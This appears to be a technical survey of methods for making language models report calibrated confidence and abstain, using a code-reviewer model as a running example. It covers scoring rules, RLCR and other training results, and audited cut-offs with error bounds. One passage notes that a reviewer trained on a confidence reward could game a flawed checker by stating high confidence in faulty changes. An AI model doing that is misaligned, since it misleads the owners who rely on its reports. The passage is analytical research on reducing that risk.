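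A faulty checker also does less harm when the reviewer must report its confidence than when it can abstain for a fixed score. If the checker marks one correct verdict in ten as wrong, a perfect reviewer learns to report 0.9 instead of 1. If the checker errs equally often on all correct verdicts and never passes a wrong one, the owner can correct the reports without retraining by dividing each by 0.9. Training also can't end with the reviewer escalating everything, because it has no option to abstain.

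### From abstention rewards to a confidence score

The first two approaches are closely related, because averaging ternary rewards over many thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. Take the ternary reward with threshold t, which gives 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong verdict. Let the reviewer state a confidence c, and let a program submit the verdict if c is at least t and abstain otherwise. Now suppose the owner draws t at random after seeing the report, with weight w(t) on each threshold. The reviewer earns nothing when t is above c, so its average reward is:

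- for a correct verdict, ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- for a wrong verdict, −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The reviewer maximizes its expected score by reporting p, its true probability of being right. If it raises its report from c to slightly above c, the program also submits the verdict at thresholds just above c, where the verdict scores p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c) = (p − c)/(1 − c) on average. This is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so raising the report increases the expected score until the report reaches p and lowers it after that. The argument holds for any non-negative weights, and the rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

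Conversely, every proper scoring rule for two outcomes is a weighted mixture of single-threshold scores, subject to some technical conditions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states the result in this modern form. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, linked all such rules to simple two-decision problems. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and compares it loosely to the Fourier transform, which represents a complicated signal as a sum of simple waves.

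The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives a particularly simple rule. The factor 1 − t cancels the denominator of the penalty, so the rewards are:

- for a correct verdict, ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
- for a wrong verdict, −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

The rule is the same as giving 1 point for a correct verdict and then subtracting the Brier score of the confidence report. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct verdict earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the same two parts to form the reward for RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

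An honest reviewer earns p² on average under this rule. Since p² rises with p, the reviewer does best by choosing the verdict that is more likely to be right and stating its true probability. The point for correctness is essential because a reviewer scored on the Brier part alone could get a perfect score by giving a verdict it knows to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The averaging derivation produces the correctness point automatically. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes the same connection, noting that the score at one stated threshold is the building block of proper scoring rules, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on correctness.

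### Choosing the weights

The weights determine which thresholds the reviewer is trained for. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) interprets a spike in the weights as a single application with one threshold, and a smooth curve as a range of applications. The table shows three choices for the ternary reward.

| Weight | Correct verdict earns | Wrong verdict earns |
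|---|---|---|
| All on t = 0.75 | 1 if c is at least 0.75, otherwise 0 | −3 if c is at least 0.75, otherwise 0 |
| 1 on every threshold | c | c + ln(1 − c) |
| 2(1 − t) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² |

The first row is the ordinary ternary reward with a penalty of 3. The second is strictly proper, but its penalty grows without limit as c approaches 1, so one confident mistake can outweigh any number of correct verdicts. The third deducts at most 1 point.

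The weight 2(1 − t) falls as the threshold rises, which offsets the larger penalties at high thresholds. If we rescale the rewards so that the gap between a correct and a wrong verdict is 1 at every threshold, the weight becomes 2 throughout. With this scaling, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the Brier score, which weighs all thresholds equally, with the logarithmic score, whose weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) rises without bound near 0 and 1.

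Equal weighting may not suit an owner whose thresholds are all high. Suppose the code reviewer reports 0.95 confidence in changes that are acceptable 85% of the time. In training, it loses only 0.01 points per change, the square of the difference. The owner loses an extra 0.5 per change, because the program approves the changes at an average loss of 1.5 when escalating them would lose only 1. An owner who expects the approval threshold to stay between 0.85 and 0.98 could put more weight on that range and accept less precise reports elsewhere. No rule is best for everyone, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* notes that different proper rules often rank the same forecasters differently.

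### Adding an option to abstain

A designer can also combine the approaches by letting the reviewer either state a probability or abstain for a fixed reward r. Suppose the reviewer states the probability that a change is acceptable and earns 1 minus the Brier score. If the true probability is p, an honest report earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average. This average is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.75 at p = 0.5.

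With r = 0.84, the reviewer should abstain when 1 − p(1 − p) is less than 0.84. The two are equal at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so the reviewer abstains between those values and reports its probability outside that range. In general, the band extends √(r − 0.75) on either side of 0.5, so a reward of 0.75 or less never makes abstaining worthwhile.

The reviewer's best expected score is now the larger of the U-shaped curve and a flat line at 0.84, the score for abstaining. As Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, the expected score of any fixed report is a straight line in the true probability. A truthful reviewer always gets the highest line, so its best expected score forms a convex curve. The curve stays convex when abstaining adds a flat line.

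*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) states that a convex curve gives a proper scoring rule and a strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper one. The curve for the rule with the abstain option has a straight stretch, so it is not strictly convex, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Reviewers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both do best by abstaining, so the owner cannot tell them apart.

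A reviewer that abstains between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves no record of its probabilities in that range. If the owner later wants fewer escalations, they might decide to reject changes below 0.3, but they cannot tell which changes those are. An engineer with forty escalated changes and time for fifteen cannot start with the most doubtful. Audits cannot check the reviewer's calibration in that range. A reviewer that always reports its probability avoids these problems, and a program can still escalate every change between 0.2 and 0.8.

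A fixed r also makes the band symmetrical, whereas the code reviewer should escalate between 0.5 and 0.9. The owner can fix this by basing the reward for abstaining on what the engineer finds. If abstaining earns 0.95 when the change is acceptable and 0.55 when it is not, the expected reward is 0.55 + 0.4p. This line crosses the curve at 0.5 and 0.9.

The flat stretch also weakens the incentive to investigate. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats a scoring rule as payment for an agent who chooses how much effort to spend gathering evidence. Suppose the code reviewer starts at 0.5, and reading another file would move it to either 0.3 or 0.7. Under the plain Brier rule, its expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.79. With the abstain option, it stays at 0.84, so even a small score deduction for the extra reading would make the reviewer skip it.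 If the file would move it to 0.1 or 0.9, the abstain option reduces the gain from 0.16 to 0.07.

Straight stretches in the scoring curve can also encourage effort, however. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that a curve made of two straight pieces, meeting at the agent's starting probability, gives the strongest incentive to acquire information. A plain accuracy score has this shape for a reviewer that starts at 0.5. If reading a file moves the reviewer's probability to 0.3 or 0.7, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2 points compared with 0.04 under the Brier rule. The incentive depends on where the curve bends, and an abstain option makes the curve flat around 0.5, where the most doubtful cases start.

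### RLCR on factual questions

Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 questions came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

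The experiments compared RLCR with a model trained only on correctness. That model's confidence came either from its own statement or from a separate seven-billion-parameter classifier that read its reasoning and estimated whether the answer was right. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six sets of questions that the models had not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

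| Method | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

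RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time but gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on almost every question, so no threshold could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The separate classifier solved much of that problem on familiar questions and less of it on new ones, and it requires running two large models.

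The reward contributed more to these results than the instructions to analyse uncertainty, although the analysis also helped. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens (113 against 249).

The results varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.38 after training on correctness and 0.09 after RLCR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.36 and 0.23. AUROC reached only 0.58 for both models, so their calibration improved but their ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones did not improve much.

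### RLCR in mathematics and on unfamiliar material

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR and the correctness-only model both solved about 73% of test problems, but RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

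RLCR's analyses were often generic here, so the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 as well, but accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

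The averages over unfamiliar questions hide underconfidence on some datasets and overconfidence on others. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR answered 91.3% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.30. With accuracy that high, most of the error must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, it answered 12.1% correctly with a calibration error of 0.34, which must come mostly from overconfidence. An owner who applied the same threshold to both datasets would escalate many correct answers on CommonsenseQA and accept too many wrong ones on SimpleQA.

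The model could also contradict itself. If it answers the same question several times, its average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it. A code reviewer with this fault might approve a change with 0.8 confidence on one run and reject it with 0.7 confidence on the next.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a ternary reward, giving 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. To measure its calibration on HotpotQA, they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.69. This shows that rewarding abstention is a poor way to teach a model probabilities, but it does not test what the ternary reward trains, which is the decision whether to abstain. When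 Mohamadi and colleagues compared abstention decisions, the ternary models did better.

### Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried a more direct method. They drew a random threshold t for each training problem, stated it in the prompt, and applied Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, abstained at about the same rate regardless of the threshold. It also abstained too much at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

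They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds before training. When rewards are rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and every threshold has equal weight, this gives the same reward as RLCR. A second version put extra weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a reward similar to the logarithmic score.

Averaging in advance also removes the noise from drawing random thresholds. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, calculate that noise for evaluation. They ask only whether a hidden probability exceeds one random threshold, and show that a suitably weighted score is correct on average. The random draw adds up to 1/3 to the variance of the Brier score on each item, and can add much more to that of the logarithmic score when the model is confidently wrong. Wu and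 colleagues' first method had a further difficulty, because the model had to learn how to respond to each threshold as well as how likely it was to be right.

The third method needs no stated confidence. Wu and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is based on correctness, the critic learns to predict the chance of success by minimizing a squared error, which amounts to a Brier score. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of each answer as the confidence.

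All the methods trained models on mathematics problems. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last column measures how much abstaining improves the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. It is a logarithm, so 0.8 means the ratio roughly doubles.

| Model | Correct without abstaining | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain from abstaining |
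|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.084 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.101 |
| Equal weights (same reward as RLCR) | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.802 |
| Extra weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 1.097 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.207 |

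Training on confidence made the model much better at identifying its wrong answers without reducing accuracy. The equal-weights model also nearly met the requirement for one model to suit many owners. At almost every threshold t, the fraction of correct answers was above t among those it kept and below t among those it withheld.

The small model gains more from abstaining than GPT-5 does, but the last column measures improvement over each model's own starting point. Without abstaining, GPT-5 gives about 2.1 correct answers for every wrong one, and the 4-billion-parameter model gives about 0.65. Applying the gains in the table raises these ratios to about 2.6 and 1.5. An owner who wants many correct answers and few wrong ones is still better off with GPT-5. GPT-5 had received only a prompt, without this training, and newer models may report their confidence better.

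Wu and colleagues extended the method to individual steps of a solution, which could help a reviewer show an engineer which part of a change is doubtful. The model stated its confidence in each step, and training scored only the lowest confidence against whether the final answer was correct. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 before training to 0.788 after. However, the calibration error was still 0.258, about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.130), whose steps were correct much more often.

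They also tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA without further training. The equal-weights model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 before training to 0.459, similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above GPT-5's 0.098. With a cut-off of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, whereas always abstaining would have been right on 94%. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so its ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than the confidence values. An owner with some labelled examples of the new material could use that ranking and choose a higher cut-off.

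## Leaving training alone and setting the threshold from audited labels

On unfamiliar questions, Wu and colleagues' model ranked its answers fairly well even though its stated confidences were far off. The third approach needs only a ranking like this. The owner takes any signal that tends to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, checks a sample of verdicts, and uses the results to set the cut-off for abstaining.

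The main reason to leave training alone is that a model can game a reward on its reports. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports score best only by the grades of the checker used in training. If that checker passes plausible but faulty changes, the code reviewer scores higher by stating high confidence in them. A signal that never enters the reward gives the reviewer no such incentive, although whoever writes the changes may still learn what gets approved. Audits then measure the error rate directly, so a poor signal mostly leads to extra escalations. The approach also suits an owner who buys access to a model and cannot train it.

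### From a signal to a cut-off

The owner first collects a signal for each verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, test versions of three common ones:

- Token probability: a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is true, and a program compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the reply.
- Agreement among samples: the model answers the same question ten more times, and a program measures how far the answers agree in meaning.
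- A probe: a small classifier reads the model's internal activations (its hidden states) and predicts whether the answer is right. Fitting it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

The owner next recalibrates the signal to turn it into a probability. The owner groups labelled verdicts by signal and records the share that were right in each group, or fits a smooth curve through those shares. If 90% of approvals with a signal near 0.97 were right, a signal of 0.97 becomes a probability of 0.9. An owner who only wants to limit the error rate can skip this step, because it leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged.

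A fitted probe or curve looks better on the verdicts it was fitted to, so the owner should choose the cut-off using other verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) divides the labelled items into five parts and scores each part with a classifier fitted on the other four.

Finally, the owner picks the lowest cut-off at which an upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. The reviewer's verdicts above the cut-off stand, and a program escalates the rest.

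### An example with 200 audited approvals

Suppose the owner of the code reviewer wants at most 10% of the approvals that go through to be wrong, and accepts a 5% risk that the audit results are misleading. Engineers audit 200 randomly chosen approvals. Before seeing the results, the owner lists the cut-offs to test, from strictest to loosest. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 10 for a wrong approval and 1 for an escalation.

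| Cut-off | Approvals kept | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Owner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 150 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 140 |
| 0.85 | 130 | 7 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 140 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 170 |
| None | 200 | 28 | 14.0% | not tested | 280 |

If k of n approvals are wrong, the bound is the highest true error rate that would still produce k or fewer errors at least 5% of the time, assuming the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It first exceeds 10% at a threshold of 0.80, so the owner stops there and uses 0.85. The program then escalates 35% of approvals.

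Small audits cannot support strict limits. Even with no errors, it takes 29 approvals to bring the bound below 10% and 299 to bring it below 1%. A list of cut-offs that starts too strictly also fails at once, because if the first cut-off keeps only ten approvals, the bound is still 26% even when all ten are right.

An error limit applies to the average of the accepted verdicts, whereas Chow's rule applies to each one. A limit of 13% would have accepted the 20 approvals between 0.80 and 0.85, even though 5 of them are wrong. Keeping those approvals gives a loss of 50, compared with 20 for escalating them. An owner who knows these losses should therefore choose the cut-off that minimizes total loss and use the error limit as a safeguard.

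Rejections need their own threshold. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a simulated example in the software library's documentation, sets one threshold for each verdict and abstains on scores between them. If the owner accepts a 5% risk that the limit for approvals fails and a 5% risk that the limit for rejections fails, the risk that at least one fails can reach 10%.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

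Let α be the owner's limit on the error rate and δ the accepted risk of a misleading audit. Fixed-sequence testing, the procedure in the example, guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of audited items, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024, *Trust or Escalate*).

The owner can test several cut-offs and still keep the total risk of choosing a bad one, whose true error rate exceeds the limit, at or below 5%. This works because the owner tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The owner can choose a bad cut-off only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. An owner who instead searches all the cut-offs and picks the most convenient one needs a stricter test for each.

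Some related methods, called conformal methods, control the error rate only on average over possible audits, so any single audit can produce a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the limit. Under Jung and colleagues' guarantee, when δ is 0.05, at least 95% of audits produce a cut-off that keeps the error rate within the limit.

The guarantee assumes that audited and future items are independent draws from the same source. It no longer holds if engineers audit only the changes they find interesting, or if the team starts writing in another programming language. Badshah and colleagues note that a new task, a new judge or a new model producing the work requires recalibration, and a cut-off can miss its target badly on a new dataset. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, not to the rate within each group. If four-fifths of approvals concern documentation and 5% of those are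 wrong, a 10% overall limit still allows 30% of the rest to be wrong.

### The cost of a misestimated probability

Recalibration from a few hundred audits leaves errors in the probabilities, but many of them cost nothing.

Let a wrong verdict cost a and an escalation cost e, so that the threshold is t = 1 − e/a. Let p be the true probability that the verdict is right. If p and its estimate lie on the same side of t, the owner makes the right choice and the extra cost is zero. If they lie on opposite sides, the extra cost is the gap between the two options:

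|a(1 − p) − e| = a × |p − t|

Under the ternary reward with abstention at zero, the loss is (1 + λ) × |p − t| points. For the code reviewer's approvals, a is 10 and t is 0.9:

| True probability | Estimate | Choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.99 | approve, correctly | 0 |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | approve, wrongly | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | approve, wrongly | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | escalate, wrongly | 0.8 |

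Small errors in the estimates therefore do little harm. If every estimate is 0.02 too high, the program wrongly approves only the changes with true probabilities between 0.88 and 0.90, at an average extra loss of 0.1 each. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, that band is five times as wide and the average extra loss is 0.5, so the owner's total extra loss is 25 times as large, assuming changes are spread evenly over the range.

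Overconfidence that preserves the order of the verdicts also costs nothing once the owner has moved the cut-off.

### Error limits for judges of preferences

Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the human label, or the majority label where there were several. To compute their signal, Simulated Annotators, they show the judge a few example preferences from one annotator, repeat this with different sets of examples, and average the resulting probabilities.

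On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. With random labels on the examples, the figures were 0.113 and 0.705. Most of the improvement there therefore came from averaging over several prompts, and imitating real annotators added little.

In the main experiments, a cheap model judged each pair first and passed it to a stronger model if its confidence fell below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-offs on 500 labelled pairs with δ = 0.1 and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. "Target met" is the share of splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

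| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Target met | Chats, 85% target: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off from observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, cut-offs from error bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

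A cut-off based on the observed error rate met the target only about half the time, because a sample is about as likely to underestimate the judge's true error rate as to overestimate it. Adding the bound raised this to the guaranteed 90%, with little change in coverage. The judges also tended to abstain where people disagreed. On the chat data, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs they left undecided.

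*SCOPE* (2026), by the same researchers as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, also lets the user set an error limit for preference judgments. It gets its signal by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, to cancel any bias towards one position.

### Error limits for judges of correctness

Badshah and colleagues' task is closer to reviewing, because their judges decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its uncertainty exceeds one cut-off, a program searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If its uncertainty then exceeds a second cut-off, it abstains.

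Four small judges were tested on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with half the questions used to set the cut-offs. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration, but coverage varied widely. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage at 10% limit | At 20% limit | HotpotQA: coverage at 10% limit | At 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
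| Judge alone | 28% | 59% | 0% | 5% |
| Second look without new evidence | 32% | 60% | 0% | 7% |
| Search prompt, no results supplied | 38% | 83% | 9% | 57% |
| Search prompt with results | 63% | 100% | 4% | 74% |

On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, changing the prompt without supplying any retrieved evidence raised coverage from 5% to 57%, although Badshah and colleagues credit the evidence for the gains.

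A better signal also increased coverage. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdicts were right raised coverage on HotpotQA at the 10% limit from 4% to 44%. Using 200 labelled items instead of 1,000 reduced coverage from 63% to 38% on TriviaQA at the 10% limit, and from 74% to 55% on HotpotQA at the 20% limit.

The formal guarantee does not cover these main results, because it holds only for a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance and the researchers searched all pairs for the one with the highest coverage. Correcting for the search lowered coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA at the 10% limit, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA at the 20% limit. The researchers argue that this correction is far too strict, since neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same items. An owner can avoid much of the problem by testing a short list of cut-off pairs in a fixed order.

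The results also depend on the labels, which another language model produced by comparing each answer with a reference. When the researchers required an exact text match instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on the Natural Questions dataset at a 15% limit dropped from 56% to zero, because correct answers with different wording counted as wrong. Auditors who wrongly fault good verdicts will likewise cause needless escalations, and auditors who miss the reviewer's errors will make the limit look safer than it is.

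### Is abstention training necessary?

Zhang and colleagues question whether training a model to abstain achieves anything that a cut-off cannot. They compare methods at the same coverage and split the error rate r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

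Qwen2.5-7B gets 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. TruthRL, the ternary-reward method with a penalty of 1, abstains on 273 questions, 235 of which the original model got wrong. It also corrects a net 45 answers, which leaves 118 errors among 727 answers, or 16%. With no further training, withholding the original model's 273 answers with the least agreement among samples removes 237 errors and leaves 161, or 22%. This cut-off removes two more errors than TruthRL's abstentions do, so TruthRL's lower error rate comes entirely from its corrected answers.

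The same was true on average over three models and three datasets. G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% with agreement among samples as the signal. It was only 59.5% with the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the result depends on a good signal.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and applied a cut-off afterwards. The table gives average error rates at each abstention-trained model's coverage. UCPO is a ternary-reward method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

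| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The probe method's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. It had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Its average lead of 1.5 percentage points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and it was slightly behind on the other two models. The researchers also fitted the probe on thousands of labelled answers, far more than a 200-item audit provides. When the method used agreement among samples instead of the probe, which requires no labels, the lead was 0.2 points.

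Accuracy training can also damage the signals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the signals that need no labels often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe refitted after training still separated them well. An owner who updates the reviewer should therefore refit the signal as well as reset the cut-off.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that giving abstention its own score worked better than a confidence cut-off, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they used stated confidences without recalibration, and the largest gap between the two methods was at a threshold of 0.91. The rewards in Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models imply lower thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Neither study compares a recalibrated signal with scored abstention at the 0.9 threshold that the code reviewer needs for approvals.

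## Why training can end in always or never abstaining

Chow's rule describes the best policy for a given reward, but training does not always produce it. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on every puzzle at a penalty of 20, although answering some would have earned more reward. Models trained on accuracy alone almost never abstain.

### Never abstaining

The simplest cause of never abstaining is a reward that scores an abstention the same as a wrong verdict. Under GRPO, an abstention then scores below the group's average whenever another output in the group is right, and never above it, so training can make abstention less likely but never more likely.

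A better reward does not help if the model never abstains, because policy-gradient training can only reinforce outputs the model produces. Suppose the code reviewer escalates one review in 10,000 and training samples eight reviews of each change. Only about one change in 1,250 then produces an escalation, and the reward for escalating has no effect on the others.

A newly added abstain token is the extreme case. Davidov and colleagues point out that the starting model gives such a token zero probability, which leaves the KL penalty on it undefined, so they compute the KL divergence over the other tokens only. This makes the penalty computable, but a designer still has to give the token some probability before training the model to use it.

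Two experiments suggest that the starting model matters. *RULE* (2025) trains models to refuse questions about material they are supposed to forget. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning refused too few of these questions, compared with models first tuned to refuse. This evidence is weak because the researchers also removed a system prompt partway through and blame that change for part of the failure.

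*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found both extremes when training agents that search for answers. With unanswerable questions added to the training data, agents given a "cold start" (usually a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning) still answered them, while agents trained from scratch refused 52.2% of questions. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9%. If wrong answers earned 0, refusing earns more on average only when the chance of success is below 5%. An untrained agent may well succeed that rarely at first, and once it refuses everything, it gets no practice at answering.

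### How the reward and the anchor lose their force together

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a KL anchor can fail to stop a model that starts by answering almost everything from drifting into answering nothing.

The analysed model decides whether to answer using a single number v, the gate logit. Its probability of answering is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which is 88% at v = 2, 50% at v = 0 and 5% at v = −3.

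Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Its slope gives the push that the reward exerts on v:

σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

The factor σ′(v) is close to zero when the model almost always answers or almost always abstains. In both cases the model rarely samples the other choice, so training provides few chances to compare the two.

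The anchor's push contains the same factor. If v₀ is the starting value of v, the KL divergence changes with the answer probability at a rate of v − v₀. The answer probability in turn changes with v at a rate of σ′(v), so the slope of the divergence is σ′(v) × (v − v₀). With an anchor of strength β, the total push on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Suppose the code reviewer has a 60% chance of being right about a doubtful change and loses 9 points for a wrong verdict. Then m = 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3. The table shows the two pushes for v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01.

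| v | Probability of a verdict | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | −0.315 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | −0.750 | +0.0050 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | −0.136 | +0.0023 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.0009 | −0.003 | +0.0001 |

Between the second row and the last, the distance from the start grows from 2 to 9, but the anchor's pull becomes about 60 times weaker, whereas a spring's pull would get stronger. The two pushes balance only at v = −298, where the reviewer would effectively never give a verdict.

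The anchor also penalizes total abstention only slightly. For a model that starts by answering 88% of items, abstaining on everything adds a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per item, far less than the reviewer loses by judging changes like this one. Che and colleagues note that an entropy bonus, a common reward for varied outputs, fades in the same way.

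### The conditions for collapse

A falling answer probability is correct for the doubtful change, which the reviewer should escalate. The trouble starts when the same push silences the reviewer on changes it could judge well. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering everything loses score on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).
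- The items share a bounded readout. The model computes v for every item from the same few parameters, using a signal that can vary only within fixed limits.
- Abstention is an action that the model can take during training.

The first condition will usually hold when the owner sets a high penalty. At a penalty of 9, it holds for any reviewer that would be right on less than 90% of all changes.

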